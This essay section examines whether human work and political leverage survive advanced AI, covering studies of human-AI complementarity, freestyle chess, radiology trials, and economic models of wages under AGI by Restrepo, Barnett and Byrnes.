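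The philosopher John Danaher reached a similar position in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argued that paid work is bad for many of the people who do it, that people should welcome the end of most of it, and that they could find fulfilment in games. He used the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which could include proving a theorem that an AI had already proved.

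A critic could reply that the person who discovered penicillin did something more important than anyone could do in a game, because other people needed it. Danaher can point out that games still let people develop skill, courage and friendship, but these don't replace the satisfaction of having saved somebody's life. Even so, it would be wrong to keep diseases incurable so that doctors could have that satisfaction.

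### Keeping intellectual traditions alive

If people value thinking for themselves, society may have a duty to keep it possible. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, consider an extreme future in which the frontier of mathematics is permanently beyond people, even with AI's help. Their main argument for keeping human mathematics alive goes roughly as follows:

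1. Human flourishing is an end in itself, and includes developing one's powers of thought and judgement.
2. Taking part in intellectual life contributes to flourishing, even if somebody else already knows the answer.
3. Each generation owes the next one the conditions it needs to flourish.
4. People learn to take part through something like an apprenticeship, which one generation has to pass on to another.
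5. So people today should not let those traditions die out.

Hadari and Koberda call this duty "intergenerational epistemic stewardship". It doesn't require people to keep today's journals or university departments, or to go on making discoveries. They also warn that the traditions could disappear because AI can do the exercises through which earlier generations became experts, and that nobody can be sure AI could restore them.

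A sceptic is most likely to question the second step. Many people live well without any interest in mathematics, and writing with a quill has nearly died out without much harm. Hadari and Koberda can answer that they want to preserve opportunities for people who wish to use them, and that losing the ability to reason is far worse than losing a writing technique. But a few good schools and clubs might keep a tradition alive, so the argument supports paying some teachers but not employing everyone who would like to be a mathematician.

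Hadari and Koberda also warn of "epistemic domination", in which a community depends entirely on systems that it can't question or replace. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that a slave with a kind master is still not free. Even perfectly reliable AI could put people in this position. Learning to think would help them question the AI, but they would need political power to make anyone listen.

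### Income and political power

Being useful has given people political leverage as well as satisfaction. In April 1893, Belgium's parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and workers responded with a general strike. Within days, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, though some men got extra votes. The strikers had leverage because the country couldn't run without them. People who did mathematics for pleasure would not have had that leverage if they had gone on strike.

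Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made this into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles one at a time, that reason to serve them weakens, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compared the danger to the "resource curse" of some oil states. A government that gets its money from oil has less need of educated, productive citizens, so it has less reason to spend money on them. Income from AI might have the same effect.

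People who earn wages because buyers want human work wouldn't regain much of this leverage. A strike by musicians and watchmakers would disappoint their customers, but the power stations would keep running. People whose approval the law requires, such as judges, would have more influence, as long as the government couldn't change the law without them.

One reply is that people already have rights that don't depend on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful groups of voters in many democracies. Supporters of the leverage argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to retire one day, and that the state still needs those workers. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a government needs hardly anyone's work.

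Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It found large oil reserves in 1969, remained a democracy, and put much of the oil money into a publicly owned fund. A similar fund that owned shares in AI companies could give people an income without work. But a government that no longer needed its people might be able to take the fund away from them. Norway also still depends on its workers, because most of its economy is outside the oil industry.

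Drago and Laine think the curse is avoidable. They want developers to build AI that makes individuals more capable instead of replacing them, and they want stronger democratic institutions. The first goal would be much harder if AI could improve on people's work in every intellectual field. The second may depend on acting early. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and people would find it easier to secure voting rights and a share in the ownership of AI while they could still strike.

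## Whether people improve the work of a stronger machine

Several replies depend on whether a person can improve the work of an AI that is better at the job. A checker has to find mistakes that the AI missed, and an experienced professional has to know when to ignore its advice. Whether adding a person helps depends on how much worse the person is than the AI and how often both make the same mistakes.

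### Averaging two estimates

Suppose an AI and a person both estimate what houses will sell for. Neither tends to guess too high or too low. The AI typically misses by $10,000 and the person by $30,000, which are the standard deviations of their errors. With errors measured in units of $10,000, the error variance, or average squared error, is 1 for the AI and 9 for the person.

If their errors are unrelated, splitting the difference between the two estimates gives an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, which is much worse than the AI alone. The best average gives the person's estimate a weight of only one tenth:

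0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9

The person therefore reduces the error variance by 10%, and the typical miss falls from $10,000 to about $9,500.

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit the general formula to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. If *a* is the size of the AI's typical error, *h* the size of the human's, and *r* the correlation between the errors, the best weight for the person is:

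(*a*² − *rah*)/(*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*)

The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. The weight reaches zero when *r* equals *a*/*h*, the ratio of the two error sizes, which is one third in this example.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight for the person | Error variance of the best average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 0.98 |
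| 1/3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −12.5% | 0.90 |

The negative weight in the last row means that the best estimate moves away from the person's. If the AI says $400,000 and the person says $440,000, the best estimate is $395,000, because both are probably too high and the person has overshot by more. In principle, a person could help by making the same mistakes as the AI, only larger. But Radchenko and his co-authors found that negative weights are unstable, because a small mistake in measuring the correlation can change them a lot. Forecasters usually set them to zero, in which case the person's estimate has no effect.

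The person can contribute less as the AI improves. If the AI's typical miss fell to $1,000, the best weight for the person's estimate would be about 0.1%, even if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. If the correlation between their errors reached one thirtieth, the person's estimate would stop helping.

The person also has to compete with a second AI. If two AIs each typically miss by $10,000 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates would still reduce the error variance to 0.9 times that of one AI alone. The second AI could therefore share most of the first one's mistakes and help as much as a person who shared none of those mistakes.

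In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) measured how closely people's errors match those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.96 on a large set of forecasting questions, perhaps because an unexpected event makes both people's and AI's forecasts wrong. The correlation was only 0.22 for predictions by people and the models of the results of 43 social science experiments.

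People were more accurate than the AI on those experiments, and adding the AI's predictions helped only a little. Byun and Wilder combined people's and the AI's predictions using a cautious rule designed for someone who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. Combining them reduced the squared error by less than 3%. When they told the AI to take a contrarian view, its own predictions got worse, but its errors became less like people's and the reduction grew to about 6%. So a partner can become more useful even as its predictions get worse, if its errors become less like the other partner's, though the gain here was small.

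### Overruling a yes-or-no answer

Averaging isn't possible when the answer has to be yes or no. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 questions, the results on average are:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| **AI wrong** | 400 | 100 |

The person and the AI disagree in 2,300 cases, and the person is right in 400 of them, or about 17%. If their mistakes overlapped more, they would disagree less often, but the AI would still be right in 1,500 more of the disagreements than the person, because it gets 1,500 more cases right overall. For the same reason, the more accurate partner is always right in most disagreements.

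To gain by overruling the AI, the person needs some sign that a disagreement is one of the 400 in which the person is right. The AI is right in 4.75 times as many, so the sign must be more than 4.75 times as common when the person is right as when the person is wrong.

A feeling of certainty might be such a sign. Suppose the person feels certain in 60% of the 400 cases where only the person is right, and in 10% of the 1,900 where only the AI is right. Overruling the AI only when certain would correct 240 answers and spoil 190, raising accuracy from 95% to 95.5%. But if the person felt certain in 15% of the 1,900 cases, overruling the AI would spoil 285 answers, and the AI would do better alone. If the AI were right 99% of the time, overruling it would help only if the person were almost 25 times as likely to feel certain when only the person was right as when only the AI was.

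Having information that the AI lacks is a much better reason to overrule it. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, because he nearly always does, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But people also see exceptions where there are none. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) includes a proof that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if they settle their disagreements in favour of whoever is right. For the person, this means finding real exceptions more often than imaginary ones.

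Partners could instead go with whoever is more confident. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), two partners who are each right 80% of the time can gain from this only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. If both are nearly perfect, the correlation must be close to zero.

### Experiments with people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They looked for human-AI synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. To compare results across different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the amount that scores typically varied.

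On that scale, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. So AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger partner would have done better without the other.

| Comparisons | Result relative to the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 |
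| Creating content | +0.19 |

The result for creating content comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though it was significantly better than the result for decisions. If AI outdid people in every intellectual field, all the experiments would belong in the row where AI is better, which has the worst result in the table.

Two tasks from one set of experiments suggest why. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, which is less than people would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and her colleagues studied, a person made the final decision. The researchers think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves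 and when to trust the AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn this. The typical participant had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told the right answers.

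Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, the average result was 0.30 better than that of the better partner working alone. With explanations but without feedback, it was 0.31 worse. The 0.30 gain could be due to chance, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and not others. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative.

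Learning might also raise a human-AI pair's score without making the person useful. In the few studies with detailed enough data, participants learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. That improves the pair's score, but only up to the level of the AI alone. To score higher than the AI, people have to learn which of its answers to reject.

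Most of the AI in these experiments was much simpler than today's. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and they checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. Almost none of the papers had been in the earlier analysis, so this is good evidence that the pattern wasn't limited to older AI.

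Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI working alone. The rest could show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve the AI's work. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably includes few experiments with the strongest current models.

Results were better where people and AI did different parts of a task. This fits the earlier argument about jobs that AI can mostly do, but there is less reason for hope if AI is better at every part.

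### Knowing whom to trust

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much a perfect combination of people and AI could achieve. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was lying or whether its plan was dangerous. They chose subjects that were difficult for AI, so people weren't far behind. The majority answer from groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

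| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only the AI right | 15.5% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

Somebody who always knew whether to trust the person or the AI would therefore be right 78.0% of the time, almost 13 percentage points more than the AI alone. People also added something that another AI didn't, since their errors were less correlated with an AI's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

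But Shi and colleagues couldn't find a reliable way to choose. They tried many rules, such as using the people's answer whenever the AI's confidence was low, but an AI's confidence was only a rough guide to whether it was right. Even when they picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better partner alone.

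Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. When people answered unaided, they were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three possible answers from the model, with reasons for each, they were right on 20.6% of them. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop. But if they do, showing people an AI's suggestions can make them worse at answering the questions it gets wrong, which are the only ones where their help is needed.

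The 13-point gain was possible only because the AI failed on more than a third of the questions. If it were right 99% of the time, a perfect human partner could add at most one point.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with stronger machines. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year, he played a match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer. He hoped such partnerships would raise the standard of play.

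In chess, people did improve the work of stronger machines for a while. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight teams in the quarter-finals consisted of strong titled players using computers. Two versions of Hydra, which ran on far more powerful hardware, had already been eliminated. One computer playing alone reached the quarter-finals, where a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it.

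The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players. Neither could have expected to beat a grandmaster unaided, so their advantage presumably came from how they used the programs.

Computers playing alone were catching up by 2007. In the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament in the series, a program called Rybka, running on 32 processors without human help, came first (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It finished sixth in the final, which Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, won playing with his wife Iweta, an International Master (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Ten years later, a program playing alone won a freestyle tournament, and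 the best team that included a person came third.

People still compete using chess programs in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any computer. Jon Edwards, a former world champion, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he beat the Russian champion in 2017 with a new idea that programs missed unless they searched deeply. But he writes that once programs began to use neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, strong tournaments regularly ended with every game drawn.

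Edwards won the world championship that finished in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards had spent thousands of hours trying to win a game any other way, without success. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, only one had a winner, leaving aside those decided by similar errors or forfeits.

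The players may still have contributed something. Edwards (2023) called it a fantasy that anyone could draw with correspondence masters by running the program Stockfish on a laptop, and wrote that the draws also reflect a huge investment of human time. We can't tell from the results whether he is right. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, then a player who improved a nearly perfect program's moves would still draw almost every game against another such program. But the results do show that any improvement is now too small to win games.

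Teams of people and computers were still beating computers alone ten years after Deep Blue's victory, but after 20 years they no longer had a clear advantage. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which the advantage of working together is also temporary. In the model, a person makes the final decision but forgets that much of the AI's advice rests on information they already have, and so counts that information twice. The pair can do better than either the person or the AI alone only while the AI is good enough to help but not yet good enough to replace the person. The more their knowledge overlaps, the shorter this period is.

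If other fields follow chess, people could remain useful for years after AI becomes better than the best human experts. That period may be shorter in other fields, because AI is improving faster than chess programs did. It could also be longer in fields such as medicine where, unlike in chess, AI can't observe everything relevant to a decision.

### Doctors and AI

The largest trial in medicine was a clear success for doctors working with AI. In Sweden, researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women having breast scans into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, AI rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and usually only one radiologist read the scan unless the risk was high.

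Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

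But no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. The trial therefore shows that AI improves radiologists' work. It doesn't show whether the AI would have found more or fewer cancers without them. Researchers would have had good ethical reasons not to test AI alone on thousands of women, which is also why medicine has little evidence on whether people improve the AI's work.

Experiments with written cases can test AI alone, because no patient is at risk. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes one by Goh and colleagues in 2024. Doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions typically scored 74% without AI and 76% with GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently gained so little from it because they didn't take enough of its advice.

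People can also rely too much on a machine's advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the same paper describes, radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists too, though less than the others.

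Changing the order in which doctors and AI give their opinions may avoid both mistakes. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone, which suggests that a weaker partner can improve a stronger one's work. When the doctor went first, the result was worse than ChatGPT's own diagnosis. But Shi and colleagues found that people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes after seeing its suggestions, so going second may help only in some tasks.

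Kahn also reports that people clicked more often on beauty advertisements made entirely by AI than on ones made by human experts. The experts' advertisements did worse when AI edited them than when it left them alone. The researchers didn't test having experts edit AI's advertisements.

### Giving the AI information

A person who has information that the AI lacks could also just give it to the AI. Somebody who knows that the man has broken his leg doesn't need to overrule the prediction about the cinema, because the AI can make a new one. The AI, as the better judge, decides how much the new fact matters, so the person doesn't have to decide whom to trust, which is the hardest part of working with a stronger machine.

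People could still be useful in this way even if AI outdid them in every kind of intellectual work, because better reasoning doesn't provide missing facts. An AI that was better than every doctor couldn't work out that a patient had secretly stopped taking her tablets if nothing in her records or test results showed it. The doctors' written cases also contained information that somebody had gathered by talking to and examining patients, so GPT-4's 92% depended partly on human work.

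However, some of this work needs skill, and AI could take over the skilled part. Knowing which question to ask a patient and noticing that an answer doesn't make sense are both intellectual tasks. Cameras, sensors and better records could supply many of the other facts. People would still have to report what only they know, such as where it hurts or what they are afraid of, but patients already do this without being paid.

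## What human work is worth when compute can do all of it

Comparative advantage might keep people in work without paying them enough to live on. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) worked out what people would earn if computing power, or compute, could do every kind of work, including physical work.

### Restrepo's two premises

In Restrepo's model, the total amount done of any one kind of work is:

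*L* + *Q*/*α*

For a given type of work, *L* is the number of hours people spend on it, *Q* is the compute firms use for it, and *α* is the compute needed to match one hour of a person's work. If *α* is 10, then 50 units of compute do as much as five hours of human work. For work that nobody knows how to automate, *α* is infinite and compute contributes nothing. Computers do physical work by controlling machines, and Restrepo counts the energy this takes as part of the compute.

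Two premises describe the future:

1. For every kind of work, *α* eventually becomes finite and settles at a level above zero. This is Restrepo's definition of AGI.
2. Total compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

The first premise makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile, because the compute may have more valuable uses.

The second extends a long trend. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007, and might one day reach 10⁵⁴. Thompson and colleagues warn that this growth may slow. The price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits.

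### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows forever. The work is supplementary if output can grow forever while both stay limited. Growing food, producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

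In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell compares bottleneck work to peanut butter, which has to go with jelly, and supplementary work to margarine, which can replace butter. Fradkin finds the word "bottleneck" confusing because other economists use it for a small step that AI can't yet do.

Restrepo proved that compute eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the population's time would limit how much of it got done, so an extra hour of it would become more and more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. At some point that hour would be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and firms would start to automate the work.

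This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, though the principle seems to imply that AI and people should do different things. Restrepo, in the slides *We Wont Be Missed*, imagined AI making all the bread and people making all the wine. The supply of bread would grow every year while the supply of wine stayed the same. Eventually people would have far more bread than they wanted with their wine, and it would be better to use some of the compute for wine. With two countries and two goods, Ricardo's principle requires only one country to specialise completely. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine the price at which they trade.

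People can still do bottleneck work alongside machines. They may also have some supplementary work to themselves, if the compute is worth more elsewhere.

### The value of the compute a person saves

Suppose an economy makes only baskets of groceries, and each basket takes an hour of planning and an hour of physical work. Machines need 1 unit of compute to match an hour of planning and 9 units to match an hour of physical work, so they can make a whole basket with 10 units. A person who does an hour of physical work saves 9 units, which is enough to make nine-tenths of another basket. Employers won't pay more than that, because compute would be cheaper, and competition for workers stops them from paying less. In general:

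wage = *A* × *C*

*A* is the output from one extra unit of compute, here 0.1 baskets. *C* is the most compute a person can save in an hour of any kind of work, here 9 units.

Because an hour of work is now equivalent to a fixed amount of compute, output depends only on the two added together. If 100 people do physical work, the number of baskets per hour is:

0.1 × (total compute + 900)

In Restrepo's model, the contributions of workers and compute are added together, so extra compute raises output without changing what an hour of work is worth. The O-ring model multiplies the contributions instead, so better machines make a good worker more valuable.

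| Compute available per hour | Baskets made per hour | Baskets earned by the 100 workers | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 8,100 | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| 89,100 | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |

As compute grows without bound, the workers' share approaches zero. In the last row, if all 100 workers stayed at home, output would fall only from 9,000 baskets to 8,910. Restrepo's title refers to this small loss. Today, by contrast, he notes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working.

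The value of the compute needed to replace people also limits wages for supplementary work that nobody automates. If wages rose above that value, firms would automate this work too. Restrepo therefore expects supplementary work to provide stable jobs but not growing pay.

Wages can grow if each unit of compute becomes more productive. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and its discoveries raise the output from every unit of compute and every hour of production work. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year and knowledge grows by only 10% because new ideas become harder to find. Output then grows by 40% a year and, according to Restrepo's formula, production workers' wages grow by 10%. These workers become much richer over time, although their share of income still approaches zero.

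### Why average wages would be higher than before

Without any automation, a person needs two hours to make a basket, so they earn half a basket an hour. With AGI, the same person earns nine-tenths of a basket an hour. Restrepo proved that, under his assumptions, average wages after AGI can't be lower than they were before any automation.

In the proof, a typical group of workers moves to a zone without AI. With constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output, even a small group could produce as much per person as the whole economy did before AI. If these workers earned less than that in the AI economy, total output would rise when they left. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been earning at least as much as they could in the zone.

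Thompson and colleagues aren't convinced that workers would gain, because today's economy is already partly automated. The example supports their doubt. Suppose AI can do only the planning and has more than enough compute for it. People then do all the physical work, and they earn the whole value of what they make because spare compute costs nothing.

| What AI can do | Wage, in baskets per hour |
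|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Planning only | 1 |
| Planning and physical work | 0.9 |

Wages double when AI learns the first task and fall when it learns the second, but they remain higher than before any automation. Restrepo's proof guarantees only that last result. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, says he expects a sharper version of this pattern, in which wages would probably benefit from automation up to some threshold and then suddenly collapse.

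How fast wages fall depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and workers have time to move to other work. But if firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for AI to learn the task, people who can do nothing else lose part of their wage as soon as AI can do it.

### When AI becomes more efficient

In Restrepo's formula, whether falling costs push wages down depends on which costs fall. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

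| Compute for an hour of planning | Compute for an hour of physical work | Compute for a basket | Wage for physical work, in baskets per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 |

In the second row, AI has become ten times as efficient at both tasks. As in the example of analyses and summaries, this doesn't change what an hour of human work is worth, because *C* falls to a tenth but *A* rises tenfold.

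In the last two rows, only physical work has become cheaper to automate, and the wage drops because people have lost their advantage in what they did best. In the last row, someone who could switch to planning would earn about 0.91 baskets an hour, while someone who could do only physical work would earn a tenth of that. If workers were split evenly between planners and labourers, and none could switch, the average wage would be 0.5 baskets, the same as before any automation. Restrepo's guarantee about the average would hold even though half the workers had lost most of their pay.

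The benchmarks Epoch AI used all test intellectual work. If robots improve more slowly than AI does at such work, manual workers may gain while intellectual workers lose.

### Whether compute can replace the "human touch"

All these results require *α* to be finite for every kind of work. Thompson and colleagues doubt that *α* can be finite for sport, because the audience cares about human struggle and achievement. If a service essentially depends on a human performing it, no amount of compute is equivalent to a person.

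Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for most of what a machine lacks. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that is as good as the world's best, knows them perfectly, never gets tired and is always available. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sport.

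In his slides, Restrepo gives a different answer to the point about sport and art. Human performers would have to compete with entertainment made by AI, and the value of a performance depends on local culture. The American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. Even if everyone considered some form of art infinitely valuable, it would support growing wages for only a few performers.

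Benzell's example of work that AI can't take over is the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony for a firstborn son, in which the family pays five silver coins to a member of the priestly class. Fradkin could imagine a virtual priest collecting the money, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted. Partly because of such cases, Benzell gave less than a 10% chance that labour's share of income would fall below 1% within a century of AGI. He still gave more than a 90% chance of a very large fall.

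### Competing with machines for land

A zone without AI would need farmland, and Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for something scarce. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Benzell is less sure and suggests that a powerful AI might use up the resources people would need to get started.

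Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, made this the centre of a much darker argument. Barnett's model starts from a standard formula for output:

*T* × *Lᵃ* × *Kᵇ* × *Wᶜ*

*T* stands for technology, *L* for labour by people and AI together, *K* for capital such as factories and roads, and *W* for land. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *k* while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of *k*⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves wages, because each worker has a thousandth as much land.

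Technology would have to double to make up for this. Barnett thinks AI might well speed up innovation enough to raise wages for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, the shortage of land would push wages down.

In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive, because some workers starved and the shortage of labour raised the pay of the rest. If AI could replace the missing workers, there would be no shortage to raise pay. Wages could then fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

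Suppose a field can either grow food for ten people or hold solar panels that power machines doing the work of 1,000. If fields are scarce, and ignoring the cost of the machines, the machines' owners would be willing to pay rent equal to the value of 1,000 people's work. To keep the field for food, each of the ten would have to pay 100 times what they could earn.

Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. These are personal guesses rather than results of the model, and they allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management.

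### What happened to horses

Something similar has already happened to horses. Clark (2006) wrote in a draft of *A Farewell to Alms* that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, and was below 2 million by 1924. All the horses could have kept working at some wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for their feed.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why comparative advantage didn't save horses. In a day, a horse can plough one acre, while a tractor can either plough five acres or move 50 tons of goods one mile. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor has time to move 10 tons one mile. If that haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

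Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay in the United States fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this only delayed the horses' decline. In the comments, the author suggests that stables, vets and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. Likewise, AI could make most goods cheap, but people might still be unable to live on a wage if housing or food stayed expensive.

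The economist Wassily Leontief warned that computers could replace workers as tractors had replaced horses. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reposted, he wrote that accepting lower wages would protect workers only for a time, just as smaller rations of oats would only have delayed the replacement of horses. Tractors could keep improving, but horses still needed a minimum amount of food.

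Mass unemployment didn't follow. The American unemployment rate passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since. But people who predicted the end of the horse were also wrong for a long time. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years, yet the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because railways needed them to carry goods to and from the stations. Engines replaced horses only when they could do nearly all of the horses' work.

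Clark argued that unskilled workers did better than horses because people are good at handling objects and dealing with each other, and because falling birth rates limited their numbers. He warned that cheaper computing might one day make those two abilities worthless, and AGI as Restrepo defines it has both.

Leontief also wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. In the 1983 chapter, he joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. For people, he proposed shorter working hours together with government payments. The average working week in American manufacturing had already fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. He argued that employers couldn't simply raise hourly pay to make up for the lost hours,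 because that would encourage them to automate faster.

### Byrnes's trilemma

Economists who expect good wages and critics who expect terrible ones can both appeal to well-established principles. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, identified three that can't all be true of AGI:

- **A.** When the number of workers grows, people find new and valuable things for them to do, so labour stays valuable.
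- **B.** When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls.
- **C.** The world economy doesn't grow by far more than 100% a year.

AGI would be both labour and a manufactured product. If its work stayed valuable (A) while AGI became cheap to produce (B), companies would make enormous profits by building more. Byrnes thinks anyone who accepts A and B should therefore expect explosive economic growth, contrary to C.

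Restrepo's model has no such explosion, because it takes the growth of compute as given instead of deriving it from how much companies would choose to build. Thompson and colleagues want future models to explain that choice.

Byrnes guesses that AI better than people at everything would cost well under 10 cents an hour to run. Competing with it could drive down people's wages, but a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the price of manufactured goods might fall even faster.

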